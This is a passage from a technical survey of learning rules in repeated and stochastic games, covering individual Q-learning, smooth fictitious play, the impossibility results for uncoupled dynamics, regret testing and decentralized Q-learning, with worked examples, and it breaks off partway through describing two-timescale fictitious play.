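Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, studied such a rule for repeated games. Each player stores one value q(a) for each of its own actions and chooses among them by the softmax formula at a fixed temperature τ. After playing a and receiving reward r, it changes that entry only:

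q(a) ← q(a) + (α / π(a)) [ r − q(a) ]

Here π(a) is the probability with which the player chose a, and α is a step size that shrinks over time under the conditions in Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The update has no term for future value because there is only one state. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners also moved q(a) towards the latest reward, but without dividing the step by π(a). In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement learning in games* (2004), which contains much of the analysis, Leslie credits dividing by π(a) to a 1998 book by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine.

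The division makes up for the fact that a player rarely updates an action it rarely plays. The player updates q(a) with probability π(a), so against an opponent playing y the expected change in one round is

π(a) × (α / π(a)) × [ (Ay)(a) − q(a) ] = α [ (Ay)(a) − q(a) ]

and the probability cancels. Suppose that in matching pennies player 1's values are 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. At a temperature of 0.1, it shows heads with probability 0.982 and tails with probability 0.018. If α is 0.01, the step is 0.0102 for heads and 0.556 for tails. The value of heads moves about 1% of the way to the latest reward in almost every round. The value of tails moves more than halfway, but in only about one round in 56. On average, both values close 1% of the gap to the correct value per round. Without the division, tails would close only 0.018% of the gap, and player 1 would be very slow to notice that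 tails had become the better action.

If the step size α/π(a) exceeds 1, the new value overshoots the reward. Leslie assumed that the values stay bounded, whereas Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, guarantee this by capping the step size at 1. Bounded values also put a lower limit on every softmax probability, so the cap has no effect once α is small enough. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the smallest possible probability is about two in a billion, so with α = 1/n the cap could in principle still matter after hundreds of millions of rounds.

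### The match with smooth fictitious play

When α is small, the values barely change over many rounds, and the randomness in the rewards averages out. The values then nearly follow a differential equation, in which the time t is the sum of all step sizes so far. Write B for player 2's payoff matrix, with its own actions as rows, and β₁(q₁) and β₂(q₂) for the two players' softmax strategies. Dividing the expected change by α gives

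dq₁/dt = A β₂(q₂) − q₁

dq₂/dt = B β₁(q₁) − q₂

Smooth fictitious play has a similar limit. Let x and y be the frequencies of player 1's and player 2's past actions. Then

dx/dt = β₁(Ay) − x

dy/dt = β₂(Bx) − y

Multiplying the equation for y by A gives d(Ay)/dt = A β₂(Bx) − Ay, and multiplying the equation for x by B gives the matching equation for Bx. If q₁ = Ay and q₂ = Bx, these are the equations for individual Q-learning. Two Q-learners whose values correspond to some pair of beliefs therefore follow the same path as two smooth fictitious players who hold those beliefs.

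The starting values may not correspond to any belief. In matching pennies the entries of Ay always sum to zero, so no belief about player 2 produces the values (1, 1). But the mismatch disappears. Let y be the average of player 2's past actions, weighted by the same step sizes, so that dy/dt = β₂(q₂) − y. Subtracting A times this equation from the one for q₁ gives

d(q₁ − Ay)/dt = −(q₁ − Ay)

The difference shrinks like e^(−t) in every game. With steps of 1/n, t grows like log n, so after n rounds the difference is of order 1/n, ignoring noise. Leslie calls the resulting values asymptotically belief-based. In the long run, player 1 has the same table of expected payoffs that a smooth fictitious player would calculate from the opponent's actions, without seeing those actions or knowing A.

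The two methods' updates match only on average, and the Q-learner's are much noisier. A smooth fictitious player sees player 2's action, so it can work out what each of its own actions would have earned and update every entry by a small amount. A Q-learner updates only the entry for the action it played, sometimes by a large amount. For an action played with probability p, the mean squared change in its entry per round is 1/p times as large as in smooth fictitious play.

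In the example above, suppose player 1 happens to show tails and wins. Its value for tails jumps from −0.2 to 0.47, and its probability of showing heads in the next round falls from 98% to 6%. A smooth fictitious player with the same beliefs and step size would still show heads 98% of the time. These jumps shrink with α, so they do not prevent convergence, but they are a direct drawback of not seeing the opponent's actions.

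Donmez and Sayin's version covers games in which a player may see the actions of some opponents but not others. The games have many players, and each player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs. The player counts the actions it can see, subtracts the payoffs due to them from its reward, and applies individual Q-learning to the remainder. The method reduces to smooth fictitious play when the player sees every opponent's actions, and to individual Q-learning when it sees none. In their simulations, seeing more actions made convergence significantly faster.

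### Convergence in zero-sum and common-interest games

Leslie and Collins proved in 2005 that the strategies of two individual Q-learners converge with probability 1 to a Nash distribution in zero-sum games and in common-interest games (which they call partnership games). The proof relies largely on the match with smooth fictitious play, which was already known to converge in these games.

In the zero-sum case, the argument is short. Let H be the entropy of a strategy, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The softmax strategy is the one that maximises expected payoff plus τH(π). Now consider the total amount by which the players could raise payoff plus τ times entropy if each replaced its average strategy, x or y, with a smoothed best response to the other's:

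V = max_π [π·Ay + τH(π)] + max_σ [−x·Aσ + τH(σ)] − τH(x) − τH(y)

The payoffs from the average strategies are x·Ay and −x·Ay, which cancel. V is never negative and is zero only at the Nash distribution. Differentiating V along the equations for x and y, and using the concavity of H, gives dV/dt ≤ −V, so V falls at least as fast as e^(−t). Since the Q-values become belief-based, individual Q-learners also approach the Nash distribution. The step-size conditions ensure that noise does not prevent this convergence.

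In a common-interest game, the shared payoff plus τ times the two entropies serves a similar purpose, because it can only rise along the path. The players therefore approach a Nash distribution, but its payoff may be low. The theorem does not guarantee that learners in the climbing game will reach the payoff of 11.

Donmez and Sayin extended both results to their games with many players and partial observations.

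### Why the limit is not a Nash equilibrium

If a player mixes between two actions at a Nash equilibrium, both must earn the same expected payoff, or it would do better to play only one. Its correct Q-values for the two actions are therefore equal. The softmax formula gives equal probabilities to actions with equal values, but the equilibrium may require unequal ones. A player whose strategy depends only on its Q-values cannot determine which unequal mixture to play. Softmax also gives some probability to every bad action, so a player using it cannot settle on a single action.

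*Generalised weakened fictitious play* (Leslie and Collins, 2004) gives a small example in which the equilibrium mixes actions with unequal probabilities. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, player 1 plays top with probability 2/3 and player 2 plays left with probability 1/3. All four actions then have an expected payoff of 2/3, so a softmax player with the correct values would mix evenly, which would give the other player a reason to change its strategy. The game's Nash distributions are as follows.

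| Temperature | Probability of top | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.522 |
| 0.1 | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| 0.01 | 0.669 | 0.336 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.333 |

At a temperature of 0.1, player 1's values differ by 0.078, which keeps its mixture uneven. At 0.01, they differ by only 0.007. The limit is then very close to the equilibrium, but the strategy is extremely sensitive to errors in these values. If player 1 underestimated the advantage of top by 0.01, its probability of playing top would fall from 0.67 to 0.43. Lowering the temperature therefore requires more accurate values.

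At a Nash distribution, a player can gain at most τ log m by switching to an exact best response, because the softmax strategy maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, and the entropy of a strategy over m actions is at most log m. With two actions and a temperature τ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07.

Hiding the opponent's actions does not cause this difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) studies players who observe after every round what each of their actions would have earned. They choose each action with probability proportional to its accumulated payoff. When this rule converges, the limit is a Nash equilibrium if and only if each player chooses all its actions with equal probability in that limit.

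In one of Funai's examples, both players receive 3 if they both choose the first action, 2 if they both choose the second, and 1 otherwise. If they give full weight to the payoffs they missed, each eventually chooses the first action 62% of the time, compared with 33% at the mixed equilibrium. Smooth fictitious play also converges to a Nash distribution, even though its players see every action.

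### Cycles and different learning rates

Individual Q-learning follows smooth fictitious play, so it shares that method's failures. Leslie ran it on a version of Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner of a round receives 1 and all other payoffs are 0. The only Nash distribution has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3. At a temperature of 0.1, the strategies kept circling this point. Linearising the equations shows that it is unstable at every temperature below 1/6. Above 1/6, the players randomise enough for small disturbances to die out.

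Leslie and Collins found that the cycling can stop if one player learns much more slowly than the other. If player 1's step size becomes negligible compared with player 2's as the game goes on, player 2 faces an opponent that hardly changes, so player 2's strategy stays close to the smoothed best response to player 1's strategy. Player 1 in effect faces an opponent that responds immediately. In Leslie's simulation of Shapley's game, the strategies cycled when both players used steps of (n + 100)^(−0.9), but converged when player 2's steps shrank more slowly, like (n + 100)^(−0.7).

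The change has a geometric explanation in this game. Player 1's strategy has two free probabilities, so it moves in a plane. Once player 2 always gives its smoothed best response, every region of that plane shrinks in area under player 1's equation of motion. The region inside a cycle would keep the same area, so no cycle can exist.

Q-learning still converges in two-player zero-sum games when the players learn at different rates. Leslie also proved convergence for every two-player game in which the slower player has two actions, provided the game has at most countably many Nash distributions and the Q-values stay bounded. The difference between the slower player's two values can then only rise or only fall, so it cannot cycle. This result covers many games that are neither zero-sum nor common-interest, but Leslie and Collins did not prove convergence for two-player games in general.

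The 2003 paper described below suggests how players using a closely related algorithm could avoid having to agree on who learns slowly. Each player draws its own exponent ρ at random between 0.5 and 1 and uses steps of n^(−ρ). The exponents differ with probability 1, so one player's steps eventually become negligible compared with the other's. This can take a very large number of rounds if the exponents are close. With exponents of 0.70 and 0.71, the steps differ by a factor of only 1.15 after a million rounds.

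### Storing a strategy as well as values

An individual Q-learner calculates its strategy afresh from its values in every round. Two years earlier, Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, had introduced an algorithm that stores the strategy as well. It is an actor-critic method, in which the stored strategy is the actor and the table of values is the critic. After each round a player makes two updates:

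q(a) ← q(a) + μ [ r − q(a) ] for the action a just played

π ← (1 − λ) π + λ β(q)

The player draws its actions from π, and each round it moves π slightly towards the softmax strategy β(q). Both the step size λ for π and the step size μ for q shrink, but λ shrinks faster, so that λ/μ tends to zero. This gives the algorithm two timescales, with the strategies changing slowly enough for the values to become accurate for the opponent's current strategy. The player doesn't need to divide μ by the probability of the action, because even rarely updated values have time to become accurate.

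Once the values are accurate, the stored strategies follow the equations for x and y given above. Here x and y are the players' current strategies, whereas in smooth fictitious play and individual Q-learning they are averages of past actions. Because the equations are the same, the theorems are similar. Leslie and Collins proved convergence to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in common-interest games with any number of players. The algorithm can still cycle in Shapley's game at low temperatures, and giving the players' strategies different learning rates again prevents this. In a preprint of the paper, Leslie and Collins (2002) explain that updating strategies slowly is a form of caution. A player that changed its strategy faster than it learned its values would be "reckless", because it would be responding to outdated payoffs.

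A stored strategy can also give actions unequal probabilities when their values are equal. Leslie and Collins used this in 2004 to reach Nash equilibrium itself. They lowered the temperature towards zero slowly enough that each action's probability stays above a constant times n^(−ρ) for a small ρ. Every action is then played often enough to keep its value estimate accurate.

They proved that the strategies converge to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, common-interest games and almost all two-player games in which one player has only two actions. In the game with top, bottom, left and right, the strategies spiralled in towards the equilibrium over ten million rounds, although each player saw only its own rewards. Near the equilibrium, top looks slightly better at some times and bottom at others. The stored strategy averages the responses to these small differences and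 settles near 2/3. Player 1 could not find this mixture from the action values alone, because they are equal at the equilibrium.

Because the temperature falls slowly, the player keeps choosing the worse action for a long time. In this experiment ρ was 0.1. With two actions, the softmax strategy gives the worse one a probability of 1/(1 + n^0.1) after n rounds, which is still about one in six after ten million rounds. This does little harm when the equilibrium requires both actions, but if one action were simply bad, the player would still be choosing it at least that often.

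## Impossibility results and learning by holding strategies fixed, 2003–2023

Individual Q-learning converges in zero-sum and common-interest games but can cycle in others, such as Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors. Other rules do better, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule finds a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one. Later researchers got around this limit with random search. In several of their methods, a player holds its strategy fixed for a long time, measures how well it does, and then decides whether to change.

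### The theorem of 2003

The theorem is about players who adjust their mixed strategies continuously. Let x be the list of all players' current mixed strategies, and u_i the payoff function of player i. An uncoupled dynamic has the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i)

The function F_i is continuously differentiable and involves neither chance nor memory of earlier play.

Hart and Mas-Colell consider sets of games in which each game has a single Nash equilibrium. They require play to converge to that equilibrium from every starting point in every game in the set. They also require the equilibrium to be stable to first order, meaning that all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives ∂F_i/∂x_j have negative real parts there. They prove that no uncoupled dynamic can meet these requirements if the set contains a particular example game and all games with nearly the same payoffs.

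These players see each other's current mixed strategies, which is more than players see in fictitious play, so hidden actions do not cause the difficulty.

One of the two example games comes from James Jordan (1993). Three players each show heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. Player i receives a_i for showing heads when the next player shows tails, 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and 0 for a match. In Jordan's game every a_i is 1, and the only equilibrium is for every player to show heads or tails with equal probability. For general a_i, player 1 is indifferent between its actions when player 2 shows heads with probability a_1/(1 + a_1). Each player's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on the payoffs of the player before it, so player 1's depends on a_3.

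The proof uses this dependence to derive a contradiction:

1. Change a_3 slightly, so that player 1's equilibrium probability of heads becomes some y near 1/2. The new equilibrium is (y, 1/2, 1/2), and no player moves there.
2. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed. Because the dynamic is uncoupled, player 1 does not move at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in Jordan's game either.
3. This is true for every y near 1/2, so ∂F_1/∂x_1 = 0 at the equilibrium of Jordan's game. The same argument gives ∂F_2/∂x_2 = 0 and ∂F_3/∂x_3 = 0.
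4. These derivatives are the diagonal entries of the matrix, and their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Eigenvalues that sum to zero cannot all have negative real parts.

If player 1 alone drifts away from even mixing, its rule cannot return it there, because its new mix would be its equilibrium strategy if player 3's payoffs were slightly different.

The same steps apply to matching pennies if player 2's payoffs can vary independently of player 1's. But with only two eigenvalues, both real parts could be zero, and the players might still converge slowly. In Jordan's game, if the matrix is invertible, at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, so the equilibrium is unstable. The equilibrium is also unstable in Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, which has just two players, who each choose a point in a disk.

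### What the theorem leaves open

The proof changes one player's payoffs while leaving another's alone, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game because player 1's payoffs determine player 2's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled dynamics do converge to equilibrium in some classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever one player improves its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. Common-interest games are the simplest case.

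The theorem also does not rule out convergence of averages to a weaker equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device draws a pair of actions and shows each player only its own action, and neither gains by playing a different one. Hart and Mas-Colell had shown in 2000 that if all players use an uncoupled rule called regret matching, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game, though the players' strategies need not converge. Under this rule, a player usually repeats its last action, and switches to another with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned by playing the other action whenever it had played this one.

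The theorem does not cover rules that use chance or memory. Players could keep choosing at random until they reached an equilibrium, but no player could tell on its own that they had reached one, because it would not know whether the others were satisfied.

### Random search with two rounds of recall

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, worked out how much memory such a search needs. Their players play the same game in discrete rounds, see everyone's actions, and know their own payoff functions. The rule for choosing actions may not depend on the round number, because a player could then use its first few hundred actions to signal its payoffs to the others, which would defeat the purpose of uncoupledness.

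Remembering only the last round is not enough to reach a pure equilibrium (where no player randomises) in every game that has one. In the counterexample below, player 1 chooses the row and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C). In every cell, at least one player is best-responding. That player must repeat its action, because the current cell could be the only pure equilibrium if the other player's payoffs were different. If neither player plays C, at most one of them can change its action, so they cannot both switch to C. If exactly one plays C, the other is best-responding and does not switch. The players therefore never reach (C, C) from any other cell.

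This example relies on ties between best responses. In two-player games where every best response is unique, one round of recall is enough. Each player repeats its last action if that action was a best response and otherwise chooses at random.

With two rounds of recall, the following rule works in every game that has a pure equilibrium, for any number of players:

- If all players repeated their actions in the last two rounds, and the player's own action is a best response, it plays that action again.
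- Otherwise it chooses uniformly at random.

Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they never leave it. From any other situation they have a positive chance of getting there within three rounds, so they eventually do so with probability 1. Both players use the repetition as a signal to test their current actions. But they search for the equilibrium at random, which can be slow. With ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, they play the equilibrium in one round out of 100 on average, and need roughly 10,000 rounds on average to play it twice in a row.

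A similar rule with longer recall handles mixed equilibria approximately. Players search for a block of K rounds whose action frequencies form an approximate equilibrium, and repeat the block once they find one. A refined version with random delays makes the players' actions independent in the long run. But for small ε, no stationary rule with finite recall can make the probabilities used in each round converge to an ε-equilibrium in every game. In a game where every player must randomise at equilibrium, the players will eventually, by chance, repeat a single pair of actions for as long as their recall extends. Player 1 then cannot distinguish this game from another in which its own payoffs are the same but that pair is the only equilibrium. To converge in both games, it would have to both randomise and not randomise after the same history. Hart and Mas-Colell avoid this problem by letting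 each player store the frequencies it has found and keep playing them, whatever happens later.

All these rules require a player to see the others' actions and to know what it would have earned by acting differently. Hart and Mas-Colell expected that players who see only their own payoffs would have to keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium, and so could at best be near equilibrium with high probability.

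### Regret testing

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, achieved this with a radically uncoupled rule. The player has a finite grid of mixed strategies and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a strategy from the grid and holds it for a block of s rounds.
2. In each round, with a small probability λ, it ignores this strategy and chooses an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the block, it computes its average payoff from the ordinary rounds. For each action, it also computes the average payoff from the experimental rounds in which it took that action.
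4. If some action's experimental average exceeds the ordinary average by more than a tolerance τ, the player draws a new strategy at random, with every strategy on the grid having a positive probability. Otherwise it keeps its strategy for another block.

The experimental averages estimate Ay, the same local Q-values that an individual Q-learner tracks. The Q-learner always shifts towards the action with the highest value, while a regret tester uses the values to decide whether to keep its current strategy and, if not, may jump to any other.

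Matching pennies shows why this helps. Suppose player 1 always shows heads and player 2 mixes evenly. Player 1 earns 0 on average whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. Player 2 also averages 0, but it averaged 1 when it experimented with tails, so it redraws. It might now draw a strategy that shows heads 40% of the time. Player 1's heads then averages −0.2 and its tails 0.2, while player 2 averages 0.2 and could have had 1. Both players are dissatisfied, so both redraw at the end of the block, and their new strategies may both be close to even mixing. If so, only an unlucky run of payoffs will make either player redraw.

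Foster and Young proved that this works in every finite two-player game. For any ε > 0, with suitable parameters, the players' behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. To prove this, they compare how quickly players enter and leave equilibrium. In most games, the probability of getting from any bad pair of strategies to a particular good one within two blocks is at least γ³/8, where γ is the smallest probability with which a player draws any given strategy. This bound does not depend on the block length s, whereas the probability of leaving the good pair by mistake falls exponentially with s. If the blocks are long enough, players therefore stay near equilibrium for far longer than they spend searching for it. A separate argument covers games in which some player has an action that is always a best response.

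The bounds in the proof require very long blocks. For matching pennies with payoffs rescaled to 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, they require a grid of about 54,000 strategies per player and blocks of about 7 × 10^17 rounds. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and much shorter blocks may work in practice. However, a rule that searches the whole grid at random is slow when the grid is large.

The impossibility theorems do not apply to regret testing because a player's current strategy comes from an earlier random draw, not a function of recent play, and because the players may occasionally leave equilibrium. With fixed parameters, the rule also fails to cover a small set of games in which some action is almost, but not quite, always a best response. Foster and Young handle these games by slowly tightening the parameters, so that behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria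 in every two-player game of a given size. Germano and Lugosi later modified the rule to obtain convergence with probability 1, again using only each player's own past payoffs.

### What payoff-based players cannot reach

The difference between exact and approximate equilibrium matters more for payoff-based players. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, calls radically uncoupled rules "completely uncoupled" and proves that no such rule makes play converge with probability 1 to a pure equilibrium in all games that have one, even if it is allowed to fail in a negligible set of them. There is, however, a radically uncoupled rule that makes play converge with probability 1 to an ε-equilibrium.

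In a working-paper version, Babichenko proved that rules with finite memory cannot even guarantee that the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium approaches 100%, again in almost all games that have one.

Players who see all actions and know their own payoffs can reach pure equilibria by remembering two rounds, so the impossibility in Babichenko's theorem comes from missing information. The theorem does not separate the effect of not seeing the opponent's actions from the effect of not knowing one's own payoffs. A player who could see the opponent's actions would still have to experiment, at least for a while, to learn its own payoffs.

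### Exploration phases in stochastic games

Holding strategies fixed has a further advantage in a game with several states. While the opponent's strategy stays the same, a player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. Arslan and Yüksel built the payoff-based algorithm in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015) on this fact.

Each player has a baseline policy, which is deterministic: it assigns one action to each state. Time consists of long exploration phases, which begin and end at the same moments for everyone. In each phase a player does the following:

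1. It plays its baseline policy, except that with a small probability ρ it chooses an action at random.
2. It runs ordinary Q-learning on its own states, actions and rewards.
3. At the end of the phase, it checks whether its baseline action in every state has a Q-value within a tolerance δ of the highest. If so, it keeps the policy.
4. If not, it still keeps the policy with probability λ, called inertia. Otherwise it switches to a policy that passes the check, chosen at random if there are several.
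5. It resets its Q-values, for example by moving them back into a fixed range, and starts the next phase.

The values in step 2 estimate what an action is worth if the player then acts optimally against the opponent's fixed policy. They therefore differ from the local Q-function of the current strategy pair unless the player is already playing a best response.

Inertia prevents two players who both want to match from endlessly swapping actions. If each keeps its current action with probability 1/2, exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2, so they match after two phases on average.

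The players reach equilibrium if the game is weakly acyclic. This means that from every pair of deterministic policies, some series of switches leads to an equilibrium in deterministic policies, where players switch one at a time and each switch is to a best response that improves on the switching player's current policy. Such switches may also form cycles, as long as another switch leads out of every cycle. Weakly acyclic games include those in which all players have the same rewards and discount factor, and suitable multi-state versions of potential games.

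Arslan and Yüksel proved that if the exploration phases are long enough, the baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every sufficiently late phase. If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to 1, and if they grow fast enough, the policies converge to a single equilibrium with probability 1. The theorem requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. The tolerance δ must also be smaller than the smallest non-zero gap between two of a player's optimal Q-values in the same state, over all deterministic policies of the others. A player who does not know the game cannot directly work out this gap, so it must choose a small δ without knowing whether it is small enough. A smaller δ requires more accurate Q-values and hence longer phases.

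A second version of the algorithm works in a larger class of games. Each player also picks an experimental policy at random, estimates the values of its current and experimental policies from the same data, and may switch if the experimental one looks better. Play can then leave a cycle through any improvement, not just a best response, but each player must maintain two tables of Q-values.

### Why deterministic policies exclude most zero-sum games

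The algorithm can settle only if the game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies, and the running example has none. In state 2 the actions affect only the immediate rewards, so whichever player is losing there always wants to switch. With accurate Q-values, the losing player switches at the end of each phase with probability 1 − λ, which makes the other player the loser. This alternation never ends, and more inertia only slows it down. At λ = 1/2, each player's advantage lasts two phases on average.

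Some zero-sum games do have deterministic equilibria, and Arslan and Yüksel point out that their class includes some of these. In a zero-sum game with one state, a pair of actions is an equilibrium exactly when its payoff to player 1 is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. If player 1 has m actions, player 2 has n, and the payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the game has such a pair is m! n! / (m + n − 1)!. The chance falls from 2/3 with two actions each to 3/10 with three and about 1 in 9,200 with ten. A stochastic game has a deterministic equilibrium only if every state's stage game has such a pair.

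Games without such a pair require mixed strategies, and Q-values alone do not determine the right mixture. Regret testing solves this problem in repeated games by drawing mixtures at random. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) applies the same idea to games with states.

### Random search over mixed strategies

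In Yongacoglu and colleagues' algorithm, a player keeps its strategy if it is within ε of a best response and is otherwise free to switch to any strategy. They call a sequence of joint strategies that obeys this rule an ε-satisficing path. They proved that in every two-player stochastic game, for every ε > 0, some such path leads from any starting point to an ε-equilibrium in at most two moves.

If both players are dissatisfied, they can jump directly to an equilibrium. If only player 1 is dissatisfied, it may have another unsatisfactory strategy that would also make player 2 dissatisfied. In that case, player 1 moves to that strategy, and then both jump to an equilibrium, as in the matching-pennies example above. If no such strategy exists, player 1 can change its strategy gradually towards a best response and stop as soon as it becomes satisfied. Player 2 is satisfied at every point until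 then, and because payoffs vary continuously with strategies, it is still satisfied at the end.

This proves that a path exists, but learners may not find it. They search a finite grid of strategies, and the last case of the proof depends on stopping at an exact point that may not be on the grid. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore gave a learning algorithm only for symmetric games, in which exchanging the players' roles leaves the game unchanged. In these games, a dissatisfied player can copy the other's strategy. If both then use the same strategy, either both are satisfied or both are dissatisfied and can jump. If the players share a grid that contains an ε-equilibrium, all the strategies needed are on it.

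The players then reach an ε-equilibrium with high probability by measuring values in exploration phases and choosing strategies through random search, without seeing each other's actions. The guarantee covers rock-paper-scissors, but not matching pennies or the running example, where one player wants to match and the other does not.

### Better equilibria and separate clocks

In common-interest games, the difficulty is finding a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium. In the climbing game, Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm can settle on the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 instead of the one with 11. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) had each player remember its scores from a limited number of recent phases, use them to estimate the best result it can achieve, and search its policies at random for one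 that does as well. They proved that players with identical rewards then reach a jointly optimal policy with high probability, even when rewards depend on a changing state.

All these algorithms require the players to change strategy at the same times. This coordination is hard to justify for players who may not know of each other's existence. If player 2 changes strategy halfway through player 1's phase, player 1's Q-values mix data from two different environments.

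Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, removed this requirement by changing the step sizes. With steps of 1/n, a value is a plain average of all the data so far. If the opponent changes strategy after 1,000 visits to a state and action, the old data still make up 95% of the average 50 visits later. With a constant step of 0.1, their weight after those 50 visits is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. However, a constant step never averages out the noise completely, so it has to be small.

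Inertia also gives players time to replace outdated values, because when players are likely to keep their policies even if dissatisfied, there are often long stretches in which nobody changes policy. But inertia slows the search for equilibrium, so the proof has to show that players still enter equilibrium much more readily than they leave it. Each player may choose its own phase lengths, provided they all lie between some long minimum T and a fixed multiple of T. Without the upper limit, a player with short phases could keep disrupting the learning of one with long phases.

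Under these conditions, the policies are at equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, given suitable parameters. The theorem again applies to deterministic policies in weakly acyclic games. Yongacoglu and colleagues expect the same changes to work for random search in symmetric games. In general games, they expect play to reach a set of policies closed under best responses, but the players may keep switching between policies in that set, as they do in state 2 of the running example.

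## Fictitious play extended to stochastic games, 1982–2022

Fictitious play can handle zero-sum repeated games that require mixed strategies, but extending it to games with several states proved difficult, even when players see each other's actions. Robinson's proof relies on a fixed payoff matrix, whereas the stage payoffs in a stochastic game change whenever the players revise their value estimates. Learning in one state can therefore change a player's best response in another, even if the opponent's action frequencies there stay the same.

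### Best-responding with whole policies

Players could avoid stage payoffs that change by choosing a complete policy for all states at once. Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007) studied such a process in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*. In every round, each player finds the deterministic policy that does best against the opponent's average strategy so far, then averages it with its own earlier policies, state by state.

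Schoenmakers and colleagues found a game with two states, and two actions per player in each, in which this form of fictitious play never converges. The game has a single stationary equilibrium, where player 1 chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states and player 2 chooses its first action with probability 1/5 in state 1 and 9/20 in state 2. The players instead cycle through eight pairs of policies in a fixed order, and player 2's action frequencies always stay outside a certain loop around the equilibrium. Fictitious play converges in almost all one-shot games with two actions per player, so having more than one state can be enough to prevent convergence. However, this game is not zero-sum, and its players maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. Schoenmakers and colleagues left the zero-sum case open.

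Another option is to treat each deterministic policy as a single action in one large matrix game. Fictitious play converges there if the game is zero-sum, but Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, explain that the result need not be a stationary equilibrium. In their one-player example, action a in the starting state gives a reward of 0 and stays there, while action b gives a reward of 1 but has an even chance of leading to a state where the reward is −4 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing a is worth 0 and always choosing b is worth −4/3. A player who tosses a coin once to pick between these policies expects −2/3, but one who tosses a coin at every visit expects −0.8. Mixing policies is therefore not equivalent to mixing the same actions in each state.

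### Values that can only fall

Vrieze and Tijs (1982), in *Fictitious play applied to sequences of games and discounted stochastic games*, kept a separate stage game for each state and controlled how its payoffs could change. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, gives the details. The method rests on a generalisation of Robinson's theorem: fictitious play still finds the minimax value if the payoff matrix changes from round to round, provided the matrices converge. The running totals include payoffs from outdated matrices, but their share shrinks towards zero.

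To make the matrices converge, the method starts with value estimates that are at least as high as the true values. In the running example 4 would do, since no reward exceeds 2 and the discount factor is 0.5. Each round then has three steps:

1. In every state, compute player 1's best average payoff against player 2's past actions. If this is below the current value estimate, lower the estimate to it; otherwise leave the estimate alone.
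2. Fill in the stage games with the new estimates.
3. Play one round of fictitious play in every state.

The estimates never fall below the true values. As long as they are at least the true values, the stage payoffs are at least as high as they would be under the true values, so player 1's best average payoff is also at least the true value. Since the estimates never rise and have a lower bound, they converge, and so do the stage games. Vrieze shows that the estimates converge to the true values and that the action frequencies approach optimal strategies.

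This method is a good way to compute a solution without solving a linear program for each stage game, but it is a poor model of two people learning by playing. Both players must use the same estimates, which come from player 1's payoffs alone, and someone must know in advance that the starting values are high enough. The method also updates every state in every round, whereas real players are in only one state at a time.

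### Two-timescale fictitious play

Sayin and colleagues removed these requirements in 2020. Each player keeps two sets of beliefs of its own: σ̂(b | s), its estimate of the opponent's strategy in each state, and Q̂(s, a, b), its estimate of the global Q-function. In the model-based version, the player knows its own rewards and the transition probabilities. When the game is in state s, player 1 does the following:

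1. It plays the action a with the largest expected payoff Σ_b σ̂(b | s) Q̂(s, a, b), breaking ties in any way.
2. It sees player 2's action and moves σ̂(· | s) a fraction α of the way towards it.
3. For every pair of actions in state s, it makes the update

Q̂(s, a, b) ← Q̂(s, a, b) + β [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a, b) v̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a, b) ]

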